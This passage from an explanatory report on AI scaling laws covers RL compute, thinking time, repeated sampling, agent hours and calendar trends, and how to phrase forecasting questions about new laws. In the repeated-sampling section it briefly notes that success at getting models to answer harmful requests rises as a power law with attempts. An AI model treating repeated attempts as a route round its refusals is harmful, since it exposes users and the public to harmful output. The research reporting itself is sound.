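Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas directly. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family in separate runs, one on maths alone and one on maths and code. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Within the fitted range, both formulas had an average R² above 0.99 and were often almost indistinguishable. After step 200, the maths run stayed closer to the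 straight line, while the run with code levelled off as the saturating curve predicted. Both formulas did well on maths tests and worse on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had tested on problems like those in training, where performance is easier to predict.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified model in which RL only makes the AI more likely to choose a strategy that works. Their proofs assume a single training problem and show that each formula is accurate over a limited range of training, with an error that grows at most as the square of that range. Because the bound has the same form for both, forecasters can't use the theory to choose between the formulas for a long extrapolation, where they disagree. Averaging the two, as with the floor and shift formulas for loss, seems reasonable until there is some sign that the run is levelling off.

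*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examines how to allocate RL compute and finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate each follow a power law in training compute. It also notes that few studies of RL scaling exist.

### Are the returns to reinforcement learning poor?

Performance can improve predictably but slowly as compute grows. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued that reinforcement learning (RL) needs about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking. He used charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much thinking raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much RL training raised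 it from about 33 to 66 per cent. The slope for RL is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute.

A second chart, of o1 and its successor o3, shows a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Taken literally, the slopes of the two RL charts imply that going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 4,300 times as much compute on the first chart and 7,400 times as much on the second, so 10,000 is a rounded figure. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same score, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5. This would fit his rule if each model had ten times the RL compute of the one before. That increase is an assumption for GPT-5, so the comparison between o3 and GPT-5 adds little support for the rule.

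Ord's argument about compute does not depend on the exact slope. When RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9 per cent. If the two start out equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 was already using equal amounts in July 2025. Ord expected a further 10 or 100 times as much RL to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further gains would require large increases in total compute.

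Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more thinking is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve. But it advises caution about the 10,000 figure, because Ord read the slopes off a few points whose scale OpenAI had mostly hidden. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, a widely used earlier method, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the company's spending.

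The published curves differ greatly in steepness. A saturating curve from 0 to 100 per cent that passed through the two ends of the o1 and o3 chart would have a B of about 0.33, whereas the largest ScaleRL run had a B of 1.7. The comparison is rough, since the first curve joins two models on a public exam and the second follows one model on problems like its training data. Still, a fivefold difference is a good reason not to use one laboratory's slope to forecast another's next run. Ord's accounting holds whatever the slope, but the number of points gained from a tenfold increase is much less certain than his rule suggests.

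### Thinking time

The steeper of Ord's two slopes is itself a scaling law for inference, the computation a model does when someone uses it. With T as the number of tokens the model writes while thinking, the law is

accuracy ≈ a + 30·log₁₀ T

in percentage points, where a depends on the model and the test. Ord found about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. These are lines drawn on published charts, with no held-out test. Some combinations of model and test rise more slowly or level off below 80 per cent. The line can't continue for long in any case, since a model that starts at 20 per cent would reach 100 per cent with about 460 times as many tokens. Ord takes it to be the middle of an S-curve.

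The constant a also changes quickly from one model to the next. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. At 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, that saving would raise the score by 28 points at a fixed number of tokens. A forecast that varies thinking time but holds the model constant therefore soon becomes outdated.

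### Repeated attempts and the hardest problems

Another way to use compute is to let the model try each problem many times. Brown and colleagues (2024) counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, and averaged the success rate over many problems. The negative logarithm of this average fell as a power law, roughly a·k^(−b). Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern for attempts to get models to answer harmful requests.

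This is surprising, because each problem on its own should behave quite differently. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is

(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−kp)

which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for individual problems and traced the power law to the spread of difficulty between them. Let f(p) be the density of problems with success probability p. The average failure rate is

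F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k·f(p) dp

For large k, only problems with p close to zero still contribute. Suppose that f(p) is approximately c·p^(b−1) there. Then

F(k) ≈ c·∫ p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where the last step substitutes u = kp, and Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. When F is small, the negative logarithm of the success rate, −log(1 − F), is nearly equal to F, so it follows the same power law. After k attempts, the model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k, and the failures that remain come mostly from those with p below it. The share of such problems shrinks as a power of k.

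Two imaginary tests show the difference. The model's average score on a single attempt is 50 per cent on both.

| Attempts per problem | Failure rate if p is 0.5 for every problem | Failure rate if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% |

In the last column the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), a power law with b close to 1.

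Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in k requires this kind of tail of hard problems. One exception supports this result. Llama 3 8B's results on harmful requests improved faster than any power law. Every prompt in that set had succeeded within the attempts allowed, so the model had no such tail.

The derivation gives forecasters a better method than extending a line. They can estimate p for each problem from a modest number of attempts, fit a distribution to those estimates, and calculate F(k) for any k. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of an ordinary line fit. For problems that the model never solved in the sample, the method relies on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the model has no chance at all on 2 per cent of the problems, F levels off at 2 per cent,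 but forecasters can't tell a p of zero from a p of one in a million with 1,000 attempts. They have the same difficulty with the floor of the loss.

The exponent b depends on the model, its training and the test, and adding a few very hard problems to the test changes it. Cheng and colleagues found that RL often raised the success rate for one attempt but lowered it for 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. Training had apparently made the model less likely to use some strategies that the hardest problems need. But on BoxNet, a planning task the original model rarely solved, training on maths raised both rates, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent for one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent for 1,024. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a repeated-sampling law fitted before RL will still hold afterwards.

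### An agent's hours on a task

In repeated sampling, the model learns nothing from one attempt to the next. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, measures how agents perform when they can build on their earlier work. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software engineering, formal proofs and games. Each can occupy an agent for at least 12 hours, and human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. The agent can test its work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which returns a score or comments.

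The team ran five models three times on each task and averaged each model's best score so far over all the tasks. The averages follow

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time since the start, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β sets the steepness. This is the ScaleRL formula with a starting score of zero and with hours in place of training compute. The fit has an R² of at least 0.997 for every model. An average of best-so-far scores can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks removes most of the jumps, so a very high R² is less impressive here than it sounds. Individual tasks show long plateaus and sudden gains.

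Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The typical error was 0.390 points for this formula and between 0.398 and 0.404 for three alternatives. A straight line in log time, which has one fewer constant, had a typical error of 0.717. The choice of formula rests partly on theory. If solved parts of a task help the agent solve the rest, the rate of progress should be proportional to both the share solved, x, and the share left, 1 − x. With time measured on a logarithmic scale, this gives dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x), whose solution is the fitted curve. The logarithmic scale is an assumption about how the amount of work grows with difficulty.

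The team tested the formula by fitting it to the first 6.5 hours of data and predicting the held-out remainder of the 12-hour period. The typical error was below 1 point for all five models. However, scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so an error close to 1 point would be a large part of the slowest model's gain. The formula also fitted some tasks that the team followed for 28 and 72 hours, but the team made those fits after it had the data.

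The agents did better with one long run than with repeated short attempts. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six two-hour runs, each starting from scratch, averaged 36.1.

EdgeBench also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months across successive models. It defines learning speed as the gain in score over the first two hours, measured on 18 tasks where the models had similar scores at the first attempt, about 7 points on average. That gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The three-month figure comes from a line through the top two models at each release date. Because the result tracks learning speed against release date, it is a trend over time rather than a law about an input that a developer can increase. The maximum score is 100, so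 the gain can't exceed about 93 points and the doubling must eventually stop.

Press coverage combined the two results. Chen (2026), in *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, wrote that agents can double their learning speed every three months by interacting with real-world environments. But within a run, the study's agents learned more slowly over time. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points over all 134 tasks after two hours and gained only 12.3 more in the next ten hours.

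## What counts as a new scaling law, and how to ask about one

Chen's headline credited ByteDance with discovering a new scaling law. Researchers have no agreed definition for checking that claim, so a forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance to "a new scaling law by 2029" is partly forecasting how a judge will read the phrase. Question writers can avoid this by setting a definition before anyone forecasts.

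### Six conditions for a new law

A workable definition of a new scaling law has six conditions. The law relates named, measurable quantities, has a stated formula, and applies over a stated range. It has passed a held-out test beyond the range of the runs used to fit it, a second team has replicated it, and it is more than a refit of a known law.

The input has to be something an experimenter can change while holding the rest of the set-up fixed, such as parameters, tokens, attempts or hours. Otherwise nobody can run an experiment that could show the law is wrong. The output needs a measuring procedure that another laboratory can follow, so "reasoning ability" does not qualify until someone names the test, the prompts and the grading. The range should specify the architecture, data and tuning of the runs as well as their sizes, because otherwise the law's supporters can dismiss any failure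 as a case it never covered.

A reasonable minimum for the held-out test is one prediction at ten times the largest input in the fit, though the factor of ten is only a convention. The ScaleRL forecasts, at two to three times the fitted compute, would not meet this minimum, while the particle-physics law would meet it at 113 times. The permitted error should be a fraction of the change in the output, since a loss that hardly changes is easy to predict to within 1 per cent.

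Replication mainly protects against luck. Suppose 20 teams each test five useless formulas, and each formula has a 5 per cent chance of passing its held-out test. On average, five will pass, and the teams will want to publish those. If a second team tests each of the five on new runs, with the same chance of a lucky pass, an average of 0.25 will pass again. The second team should also vary the set-up. Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 exponent on two datasets while they kept the original study's flaws, so an exact copy of that study would have confirmed a biased result.

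Novelty is the hardest condition to define. To count as new, a law should either cover an input or output that no tested law covers, or have a formula whose predictions differ measurably from the old formula's at a scale some laboratory can reach. New constants for an old formula are a revision, even when they matter as much as the 2024 correction to Chinchilla did.

### Trends over calendar time

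Release date fails the condition on inputs because waiting does not improve a finished model. A curve plotted against release date describes what developers did over that period, including how much they spent, and it will change if they behave differently.

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The horizon could serve perfectly well as the output of a scaling law. Suppose it followed a power law in training compute, h = k·C^a, and that compute grew exponentially, C = C₀·e^(gt). Then

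h = k·C₀^a·e^(agt)

and the horizon doubles every ln 2/(ag) years. If compute quadruples every year and a is 1.5, the doubling time is four months. If developers slow down and only double their compute each year, the doubling time becomes eight months, although a is still 1.5 and the law has not changed. In practice better methods also raise the horizon, so the trend alone doesn't reveal a.

The trend also depends on the period chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's data by release date and places recent progress on the roughly linear part of the curve. The fit minimises squared error in the horizon itself, so a 10 per cent error on a five-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as the same error on a five-minute one, and the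 newest models largely determine the curve. The paper does not test the fit on held-out data because the dataset is small. METR's figure for the longest horizon rose from 320 minutes in January to at least 16 hours in May. That is faster than linear growth would suggest, although METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

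The Densing Law has "law" in its name but is also a trend. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, trained small reference models, fitted their loss to N and D, and converted loss into benchmark scores with a sigmoid. Working backwards from any model's score gives its effective size, the number of parameters that a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need for the same score. Density is the effective size divided by the actual size. For the densest of 29 open models at each date, they found

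ln(ρ_max) = At + B

where t is the number of days since the release of the first Llama model and A is about 0.007. Density therefore doubles about every 3.3 months. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with scaling laws and compare it to Moore's law, calling it a trend in technological progress. Others have been less careful. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), which proposes yet another "law", describes density as having risen "steadily with scale".

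Several changes contribute to the trend. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. In a rough estimate using the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters trained on one trillion. More data alone would therefore give the smaller model a density of 2.9, and the densest models in the study reached about 3. On MMLU alone, the slope A rose from 0.0048 before ChatGPT's release to 0.0073 afterwards, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that increased investment is one reason. The comparison also isn't fully independent. Tsinghua University credits the same team with the MiniCPM models, one of which is among the densest in the study and supplied the training data for the reference models.

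The trend nearly disappears on a different test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) asked models 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, chosen because a model can't work them out by reasoning. If the Densing Law applied to such facts, accuracy at a fixed model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models with known release dates, it rose by 0.13 points a month, with an interval that included zero. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, with an R² of 0.91 across 93 models. This is a single-author preprint from a company, and models from 19 developers differ in much more than size. Still, a laboratory can change the number of parameters, so the relation between accuracy and size is much closer to a scaling law than the trend over time is.

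### Two recent candidates

The Skaling law meets most of the conditions. Its quantities are N, D and loss, its formula adds one constant to Chinchilla's, and its developers tested it outside the fitted grid. The three most distant runs used about ten times the compute of the largest runs in SK-Grid, some of which were also held out, but their largest model was only about twice the size. A tenfold requirement therefore has to specify which quantity it applies to.

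An outside group, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), replicated the law in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They trained models with between 48 million and 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, searched for good learning rates and batch sizes at each scale, and kept the largest model out of the fit. The typical error on that model was 0.0056 nats for the Skaling law and 0.0174 for the additive law. Their interaction exponent of 0.41 is within the range that Videau and colleagues had found. They also considered adding a separate interaction term to the additive formula, but the term would have had to be negative to match their runs, which could make the predicted loss rise with more data. The held-out model was less than twice the size of the largest fitted one, so the replication supports the interaction more than long extrapolations.

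Reasonable judges would disagree mainly about novelty. Busbridge and colleagues had already used the formula in 2025 and noted in a footnote that it fitted better than the older forms. The 2025 Farseer law also represented the interaction, using nine constants. A judge who asks whether the formula is new would say no, while one who asks whether anyone had previously shown that the interaction matters and improves extrapolation would probably say yes. It seems best to treat the Skaling law as a revision of a known law's form, because it has the same inputs and output as Chinchilla's.

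The EdgeBench curve, by contrast, has a new input, an agent's hours on a task, and a familiar formula. *EdgeBench* stresses that earlier researchers had used the same S-shape for benchmark scores as pretraining grows. The held-out test is weaker because it covers less than twice the fitted time, and scores changed little over that period. The curve also won't meet the replication condition until someone repeats the analysis, which used about 38,000 hours of interaction. A judge might also object to hours as an input, because if the same model is served twice as fast, the agent can write twice as many tokens in an hour, and the curve will shift even though the agent's learning has not changed. A lenient judge would already call the curve a law, while a strict one would call it a promising candidate.

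### What "scaling has broken down" can mean

Questions about the failure of scaling need the same care, because people use the phrase for several claims with different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the loss no longer follows its fitted curve. Testing this requires comparing a large, well-tuned run with a prediction from smaller ones. A bend in a plot of the reducible loss isn't enough, because a wrong value for the irreducible loss also bends the line. A broader claim is that the loss is still falling as predicted but scores on useful tasks have stopped rising. That could happen if the tasks depend on skills that the training text hardly covers, or if scores have reached the tests' ceiling.

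Other people mean that scores still improve, but not by enough to justify the money. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains how this can happen while the pretraining law holds. It puts spending on GPT-4.5 at about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the reasoning methods developed around September 2024, tripling the post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling the pretraining compute, and would have cost about $4 million more instead of $400 million more. A developer facing those prices will stop enlarging its pretraining runs.

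The claim can also be about supply. If developers run out of good text, chips or electricity, nobody can find out whether the law would have continued. The broadest claim is that nothing improves with scale any more. It covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking time, so a single disappointing model can't establish it.

Markets on the subject tend to mix these claims. In the comments on Manifold's *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns*, a trader pointed out that language models already need exponentially more resources for a linear improvement, which is what diminishing returns means. Commenters then discussed whether a curve would have to bend in the model's favour for the market to resolve NO. If so, a GPT-5 exactly on the predicted curve would count as a clear sign of diminishing returns. Manifold's *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall* has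 a similar problem, and one commenter wondered whether progress would have to be "greatly slowed" or only "somewhat slowed".

### A repeat of Chinchilla with a higher data exponent

Manifold's *If the experiment in the Chinchilla paper is repeated* looks much more exact. It resolves YES if the first credible replication before 2026 gives a best estimate above 0.320 for β, the data exponent. The replicators may use another architecture and fitting method, but most of their text must come from a broad crawl of the web. If nobody repeats the experiment, the market resolves N/A, which cancels it and returns the traders' stakes. The creator judges whether the study is credible and, at their "sole discretion", whether its text is similar enough.

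The 2024 refit gave a β of about 0.37, so the outcome could depend on whether it counts as a replication. The criteria define a replication as a fit of the formula to "new data", which should exclude the refit because it used measurements reconstructed from the original study. But a later sentence requires only a fit to "the relevant data", which leaves a little room to argue that the refit counts. A copy of the page from December 2025, more than a year after the refit, shows the market still open at 66 per cent with six traders, so the creator had evidently not accepted the refit as decisive.

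The refit causes a deeper problem by changing the baseline. The creator wanted to know whether AI models would learn more efficiently from data, and chose a threshold a little above Chinchilla's published 0.28. But the correct figure for the Chinchilla runs was already about 0.37, so a new study with an exponent of 0.33 would resolve the market YES even though efficiency had fallen by the creator's measure. The published confidence intervals may have made 0.28 look more certain than it was. *Chinchilla Scaling* calculates that intervals so narrow would have required hundreds of thousands of runs, but the Chinchilla team probably had about 400.

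Several teams have fitted the additive formula to different runs, and their results show how much the answer depends on which study comes first.

| Runs | Data exponent β | Above 0.320? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.28 | No |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 0.37 | Yes |
| Farseer | 0.24 | No |
| SK-Grid, full grid | 0.31 | No |
| SK-Grid, low-compute edges only | 0.36 | Yes |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.25 | No |

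The last four estimates appeared in 2026, too late for this market. The two SK-Grid estimates come from the same models and text, and they fall on opposite sides of the threshold only because Videau and colleagues fitted different subsets of the runs. The OpenEuroLLM estimate has a standard error of 0.08, so the true value could easily be above 0.32. A better question would require a minimum number of runs and a minimum spread of token-to-parameter ratios, and would resolve YES only if the whole confidence interval lay above the threshold.

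The market also depends on what researchers choose to publish. The valley method, which *Systematic Biases in IsoFLOP Parabola Fits* describes as arguably the most widely adopted, gives only the ratio β/(α+β), which is one half whether α and β are both 0.28 or both 0.37. A laboratory could therefore repeat this part of the Chinchilla study, publish all its results, and still not provide the number needed to resolve the market.

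### A model that nobody has a reason to train

Metaculus' *If and when this graph is extended to 10^14 parameter models trained* (2021) involves a much larger extrapolation. Forecasters predict whether the learning curve of a 10^14-parameter model will have "slowed down substantially" after 10^14 tokens of data similar in quality to the original. The question closes in 2037 and is due to resolve in 2050. Its 29 forecasters gave a probability of 30 per cent.

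The run would take 6 × 10^28 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Metaculus' *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022) resolved at 2.1 × 10^25, so the hypothetical run is nearly 3,000 times as large. It would use one token per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 22 trillion parameters on 450 trillion tokens. The question about the hypothetical run dates from 2021, before Chinchilla, when the 2020 law still favoured very large models. A developer who could afford the run today would have little reason to train with so few tokens per parameter, so the condition may never be met.

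"Slowed down substantially" has no threshold, and the answer depends on whether the graph shows the total loss or the loss above the floor. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, increasing the data from 10^10 to 10^11 tokens lowers the loss of a model this size by 0.26 nats, while increasing it from 10^13 to 10^14 lowers it by 0.02. A graph of the total loss would therefore look almost flat at the larger scale even if the law held perfectly, while a graph of the loss above the floor would show a much steadier decline. The forecaster needs to know which graph the judge will use in 2050, but the judge may not work in the field yet.

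Shortening the horizon doesn't help if the criteria remain loose. Barnett (2020) asked about the same number of parameters in *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026*, which resolved Yes in March 2022. Its title doesn't mention a language model or a number of tokens, so a model could satisfy it without revealing anything about the learning curve.

### GPT-4's unpublished figures

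To resolve Manifold's *Will GPT-4 be trained (roughly) compute-optimally using the best-known scaling laws*, a judge needs to know how many parameters GPT-4 has and how many tokens it was trained on, and OpenAI has published neither. The market allows a 20 per cent error. For example, its creator wrote that a model with 100 billion parameters would need 12 trillion tokens, so anything from about 10 to 14 trillion would count.

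This example conflicts with the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 2 trillion tokens. The figure of 12 trillion appears to come from the error in Chinchilla's published constants. Putting N = 100 billion into the condition for the optimum, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, gives D = 11.8 trillion with the original constants and 1.8 trillion with the corrected ones. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was, would therefore fall short of the market's example by a factor of six.

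An estimate of GPT-4's compute doesn't settle the question either. If C is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, then N times D is 3.5 × 10^24. That fits both 420 billion parameters with 8.4 trillion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter, and a trillion parameters with 3.5 trillion tokens. Outsiders would have to estimate N separately. Li's method infers a model's size from its recall of obscure facts, but its 90 per cent interval extends about threefold in each direction. At a fixed C, an N three times too high makes D three times too low, so the estimated ratio of tokens to parameters is wrong by a factor of nine, which is too imprecise to test against a tolerance of 20 per cent.

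The traders found other ambiguities. They asked whether N would include all the experts if GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, and the creator agreed that a law for such models would then apply. They also asked whether "best-known" meant publicly known, since GPT-4 could be far from optimal by Chinchilla's law if OpenAI had privately discovered a better one and followed it. A copy of the Manifold page from April 2025, two years after GPT-4's release, shows the market still open at 30 per cent.

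Some question writers have added rules for secret models, but these rules can defeat the question's purpose. Manifold's *Will a language model comparable to GPT-4 be trained* is about a model that needs roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training energy, but its rules allow an estimate within about one order of magnitude of that threshold. A model that used as much energy as GPT-4 could therefore count.

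### Who decides, and by what measure

A forecasting question about a discovery needs to define it. Manifold's *Will there be a test-time scaling overhang for AI aesthetics* requires "strong evidence" of a "significant" effect in two media, beyond what people previously expected. It doesn't specify a measure of aesthetic quality or whose expectations count, so two careful judges could read the same papers and disagree.

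A question that relies on one person's judgement also risks ending without an answer. A moderator cancelled Manifold's *Is code-davinci-002 just the largest non-GPT-4 model* because its criterion was the creator's confidence and the creator had become inactive. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting*, a question on what a named person would later predict about the largest training runs, resolved as Ambiguous.

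Exact thresholds solve this problem only if the benchmark remains valid. Manifold's *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence* requires a model with under 10 billion parameters to exceed 75 per cent on GPQA, 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 95 per cent on MATH before 2030. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The market can still resolve on the SWE-bench Verified score, but that score is a weaker measure of ability than the market's creator intended.

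Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word be* (2021) avoided nearly all of these faults. It specified a public dataset, a date two years away, a rule against extra training data and a standard measure, perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss per word. The median forecast was 21 and the result was 20.25, a difference in loss of 0.04 nats per word. This kind of question is easy to settle because researchers already publish the number.

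### A complete question

A question about a new law can't be as simple, but it can use the same practices. The question below completes the earlier example about groups of AI agents and would open on 1 January 2027.

**Before 2029, will two independent teams publish evidence that one formula predicts how success on a fixed set of tasks depends on the number of AI agents working together?** The question resolves YES if papers public by 31 December 2028 meet five conditions. First, the input is n, the number of agents that work on the same task and can exchange messages. All the agents use the same model and have the same token limit, and each group submits one answer. Second, the output is the share of tasks solved. A program grades at least 200 tasks, with at least five runs of each task at every value of n. Third, a paper states a formula for this share, with at most four constants, and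 fits it to at least five values of n. Fourth, the paper tests the formula at ten or more times the largest n in the fit. The prediction is wrong by at most 5 percentage points, and the measured share differs by at least 15 points from the share at the largest fitted n. Fifth, a second paper, with no author or employer in common with the first, meets the first four conditions with the same formula and a different model. Its constants may differ, but its prediction must be posted publicly before the largest run. Only figures in the papers, their appendices and their released data count. Three judges, named before the question opens and barred from forecasting on it, decide by majority before 1 March 2029. The platform replaces any judge who withdraws. If the public figures do not show that every condition is met, the question resolves NO. The platform cancels the question only if someone shows,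 before 1 July 2027, that a paper public before 2027 already met the first four conditions.

Condition 1 separates this law from the one for repeated attempts. If the agents couldn't communicate and any correct answer counted, n agents would be the same as n attempts, which the existing law already covers. The token limit applies to each agent, so total compute grows with n. The question is therefore about what a larger group achieves, not whether a group uses a fixed budget better than one agent.

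With the 200 tasks and five runs of each in condition 2, the share solved has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. The 5-point tolerance in condition 4 is about three times that, so noise alone will rarely make a correct formula fail. The required change of 15 points stops a formula from passing just because the results have levelled off, but it also excludes a law that correctly predicted a plateau.

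Condition 3 limits the constants because a flexible enough formula can fit any five points. Condition 5 lets the constants differ because they differ in nearly every scaling law, but a second team can confirm the shape. Requiring a public prediction before the largest run makes it harder for that team to try several formulas and report the one that worked. Few teams currently publish such predictions, so the requirement lowers the probability of YES, and forecasters should allow for that.

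The novelty rule only requires checking whether an earlier paper passed the same test, so nobody has to decide whether the formula is original or important. The July 2027 cut-off prevents a forecaster from escaping a bad forecast by finding an obscure paper in late 2028.

Under the fallback, missing information counts as NO, so secrecy cannot leave the question open for years. The question therefore measures public knowledge, and NO is the correct resolution even if a laboratory finds such a law and keeps it secret. A NO could also mean that the formulas failed or that nobody ran groups large enough to test them. A companion question with the same deadline would help distinguish these cases: "Will at least three teams publish results for groups ten times larger than those used in their fit, whether or not the prediction succeeds?"

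## How likely further discoveries are

A forecaster answering the question about groups of AI agents needs a starting probability, and can base one on the number of scaling laws researchers have already found. Theories of scaling and AI agents that search for formulas may also give reasons to expect more discoveries. Each of these arguments has at least one weak premise.

### Counting past discoveries

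The argument from past frequency treats discoveries as a Poisson process, in which laws appear independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. If researchers found k qualifying laws in T years, the likelihood of that record is proportional to λ^k·e^(−λT). The forecaster doesn't know λ, so they also need a prior for it. A standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to λ^(−1/2). Multiplying the two gives a gamma distribution for λ with a mean of (k + 1/2)/T. For a known λ, the chance of no discovery in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the gamma distribution and subtracting the result from 1 gives

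P(at least one in t years) = 1 − (T/(T + t))^(k+1/2)

The table uses a record of six years.

| Qualifying laws in six years | At least one in the next year | At least one in the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 18% |
| 2 | 32% | 64% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 12 | 85% | 99% |

These counts are illustrative and do not come from a literature search. A judge who applied all six conditions for a new law might accept two since 2020. A judge who accepted any published formula could reach 12 by including laws such as those for repeated data, numerical precision and reinforcement learning. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a power law. If each of those counted as a discovery (k = 45), another next year would be practically certain. The definition therefore affects the forecast far more than the prior does. With two laws, replacing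 the Jeffreys prior with a flat one raises the one-year forecast only from 32 to 37 per cent.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. More people now study scaling, which should raise the rate, but they may already have found the easiest laws. Six years of data can't settle whether the rate is rising or falling. A forecaster who uses only the last three years would give a one-year forecast of 51 per cent if both strict discoveries came in that period, and 13 per cent if neither did. Counts for recent years will also be too low, because a second team needs time to replicate a law.

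Discoveries may not be independent either. Reasoning models gave researchers several new inputs to study at about the same time, including thinking time and reinforcement learning compute. If discoveries come in groups, more years will pass without any, so the formula overestimates the chance of at least one.

The formula also gives the chance of any new law, but most questions name a particular one. With k = 2, the expected rate is about 0.42 laws a year. If 20 inputs were equally likely to supply the next law, each would have about a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a year. The forecast for the question about groups of agents should be higher than that if many teams are working on it, but 32 per cent would be far too high a starting point.

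### Where power laws might come from

A theory that could identify a regularity before anyone measured it would be more useful than a count. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists several candidate explanations for the power laws in the loss. One, from Sharma and Kaplan and from Bahri and colleagues, is based on the dimension of the data manifold. Real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw format allows, so they lie near a surface (the manifold) with a smaller number of dimensions, d. One can picture a model with N parameters as covering this surface with N patches and making a simple approximation on each. The width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d), so if the error grows as the width to some power s, the loss falls as N^(−s/d). Halving the width takes four times as many parameters when d is 2, and about a million times as many when d is 20.

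Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the skill-based explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which it learns in order of how often the training text requires them. If the n-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to n^(−(a+1)), the skills that remain after the first n contribute a loss proportional to n^(−a). If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, a model with N parameters learns a number of skills proportional to N, and its loss falls as N^(−a). If the model must see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, the rarest skill it learns from a dataset of size D has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

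The quantization model therefore ties the two exponents together, which makes it testable. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a model-size exponent of 0.35, from which the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the quantization model is accurate for model size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The direct evidence from language models is also weak, and Michaud and colleagues call their match with the measured exponent tentative.

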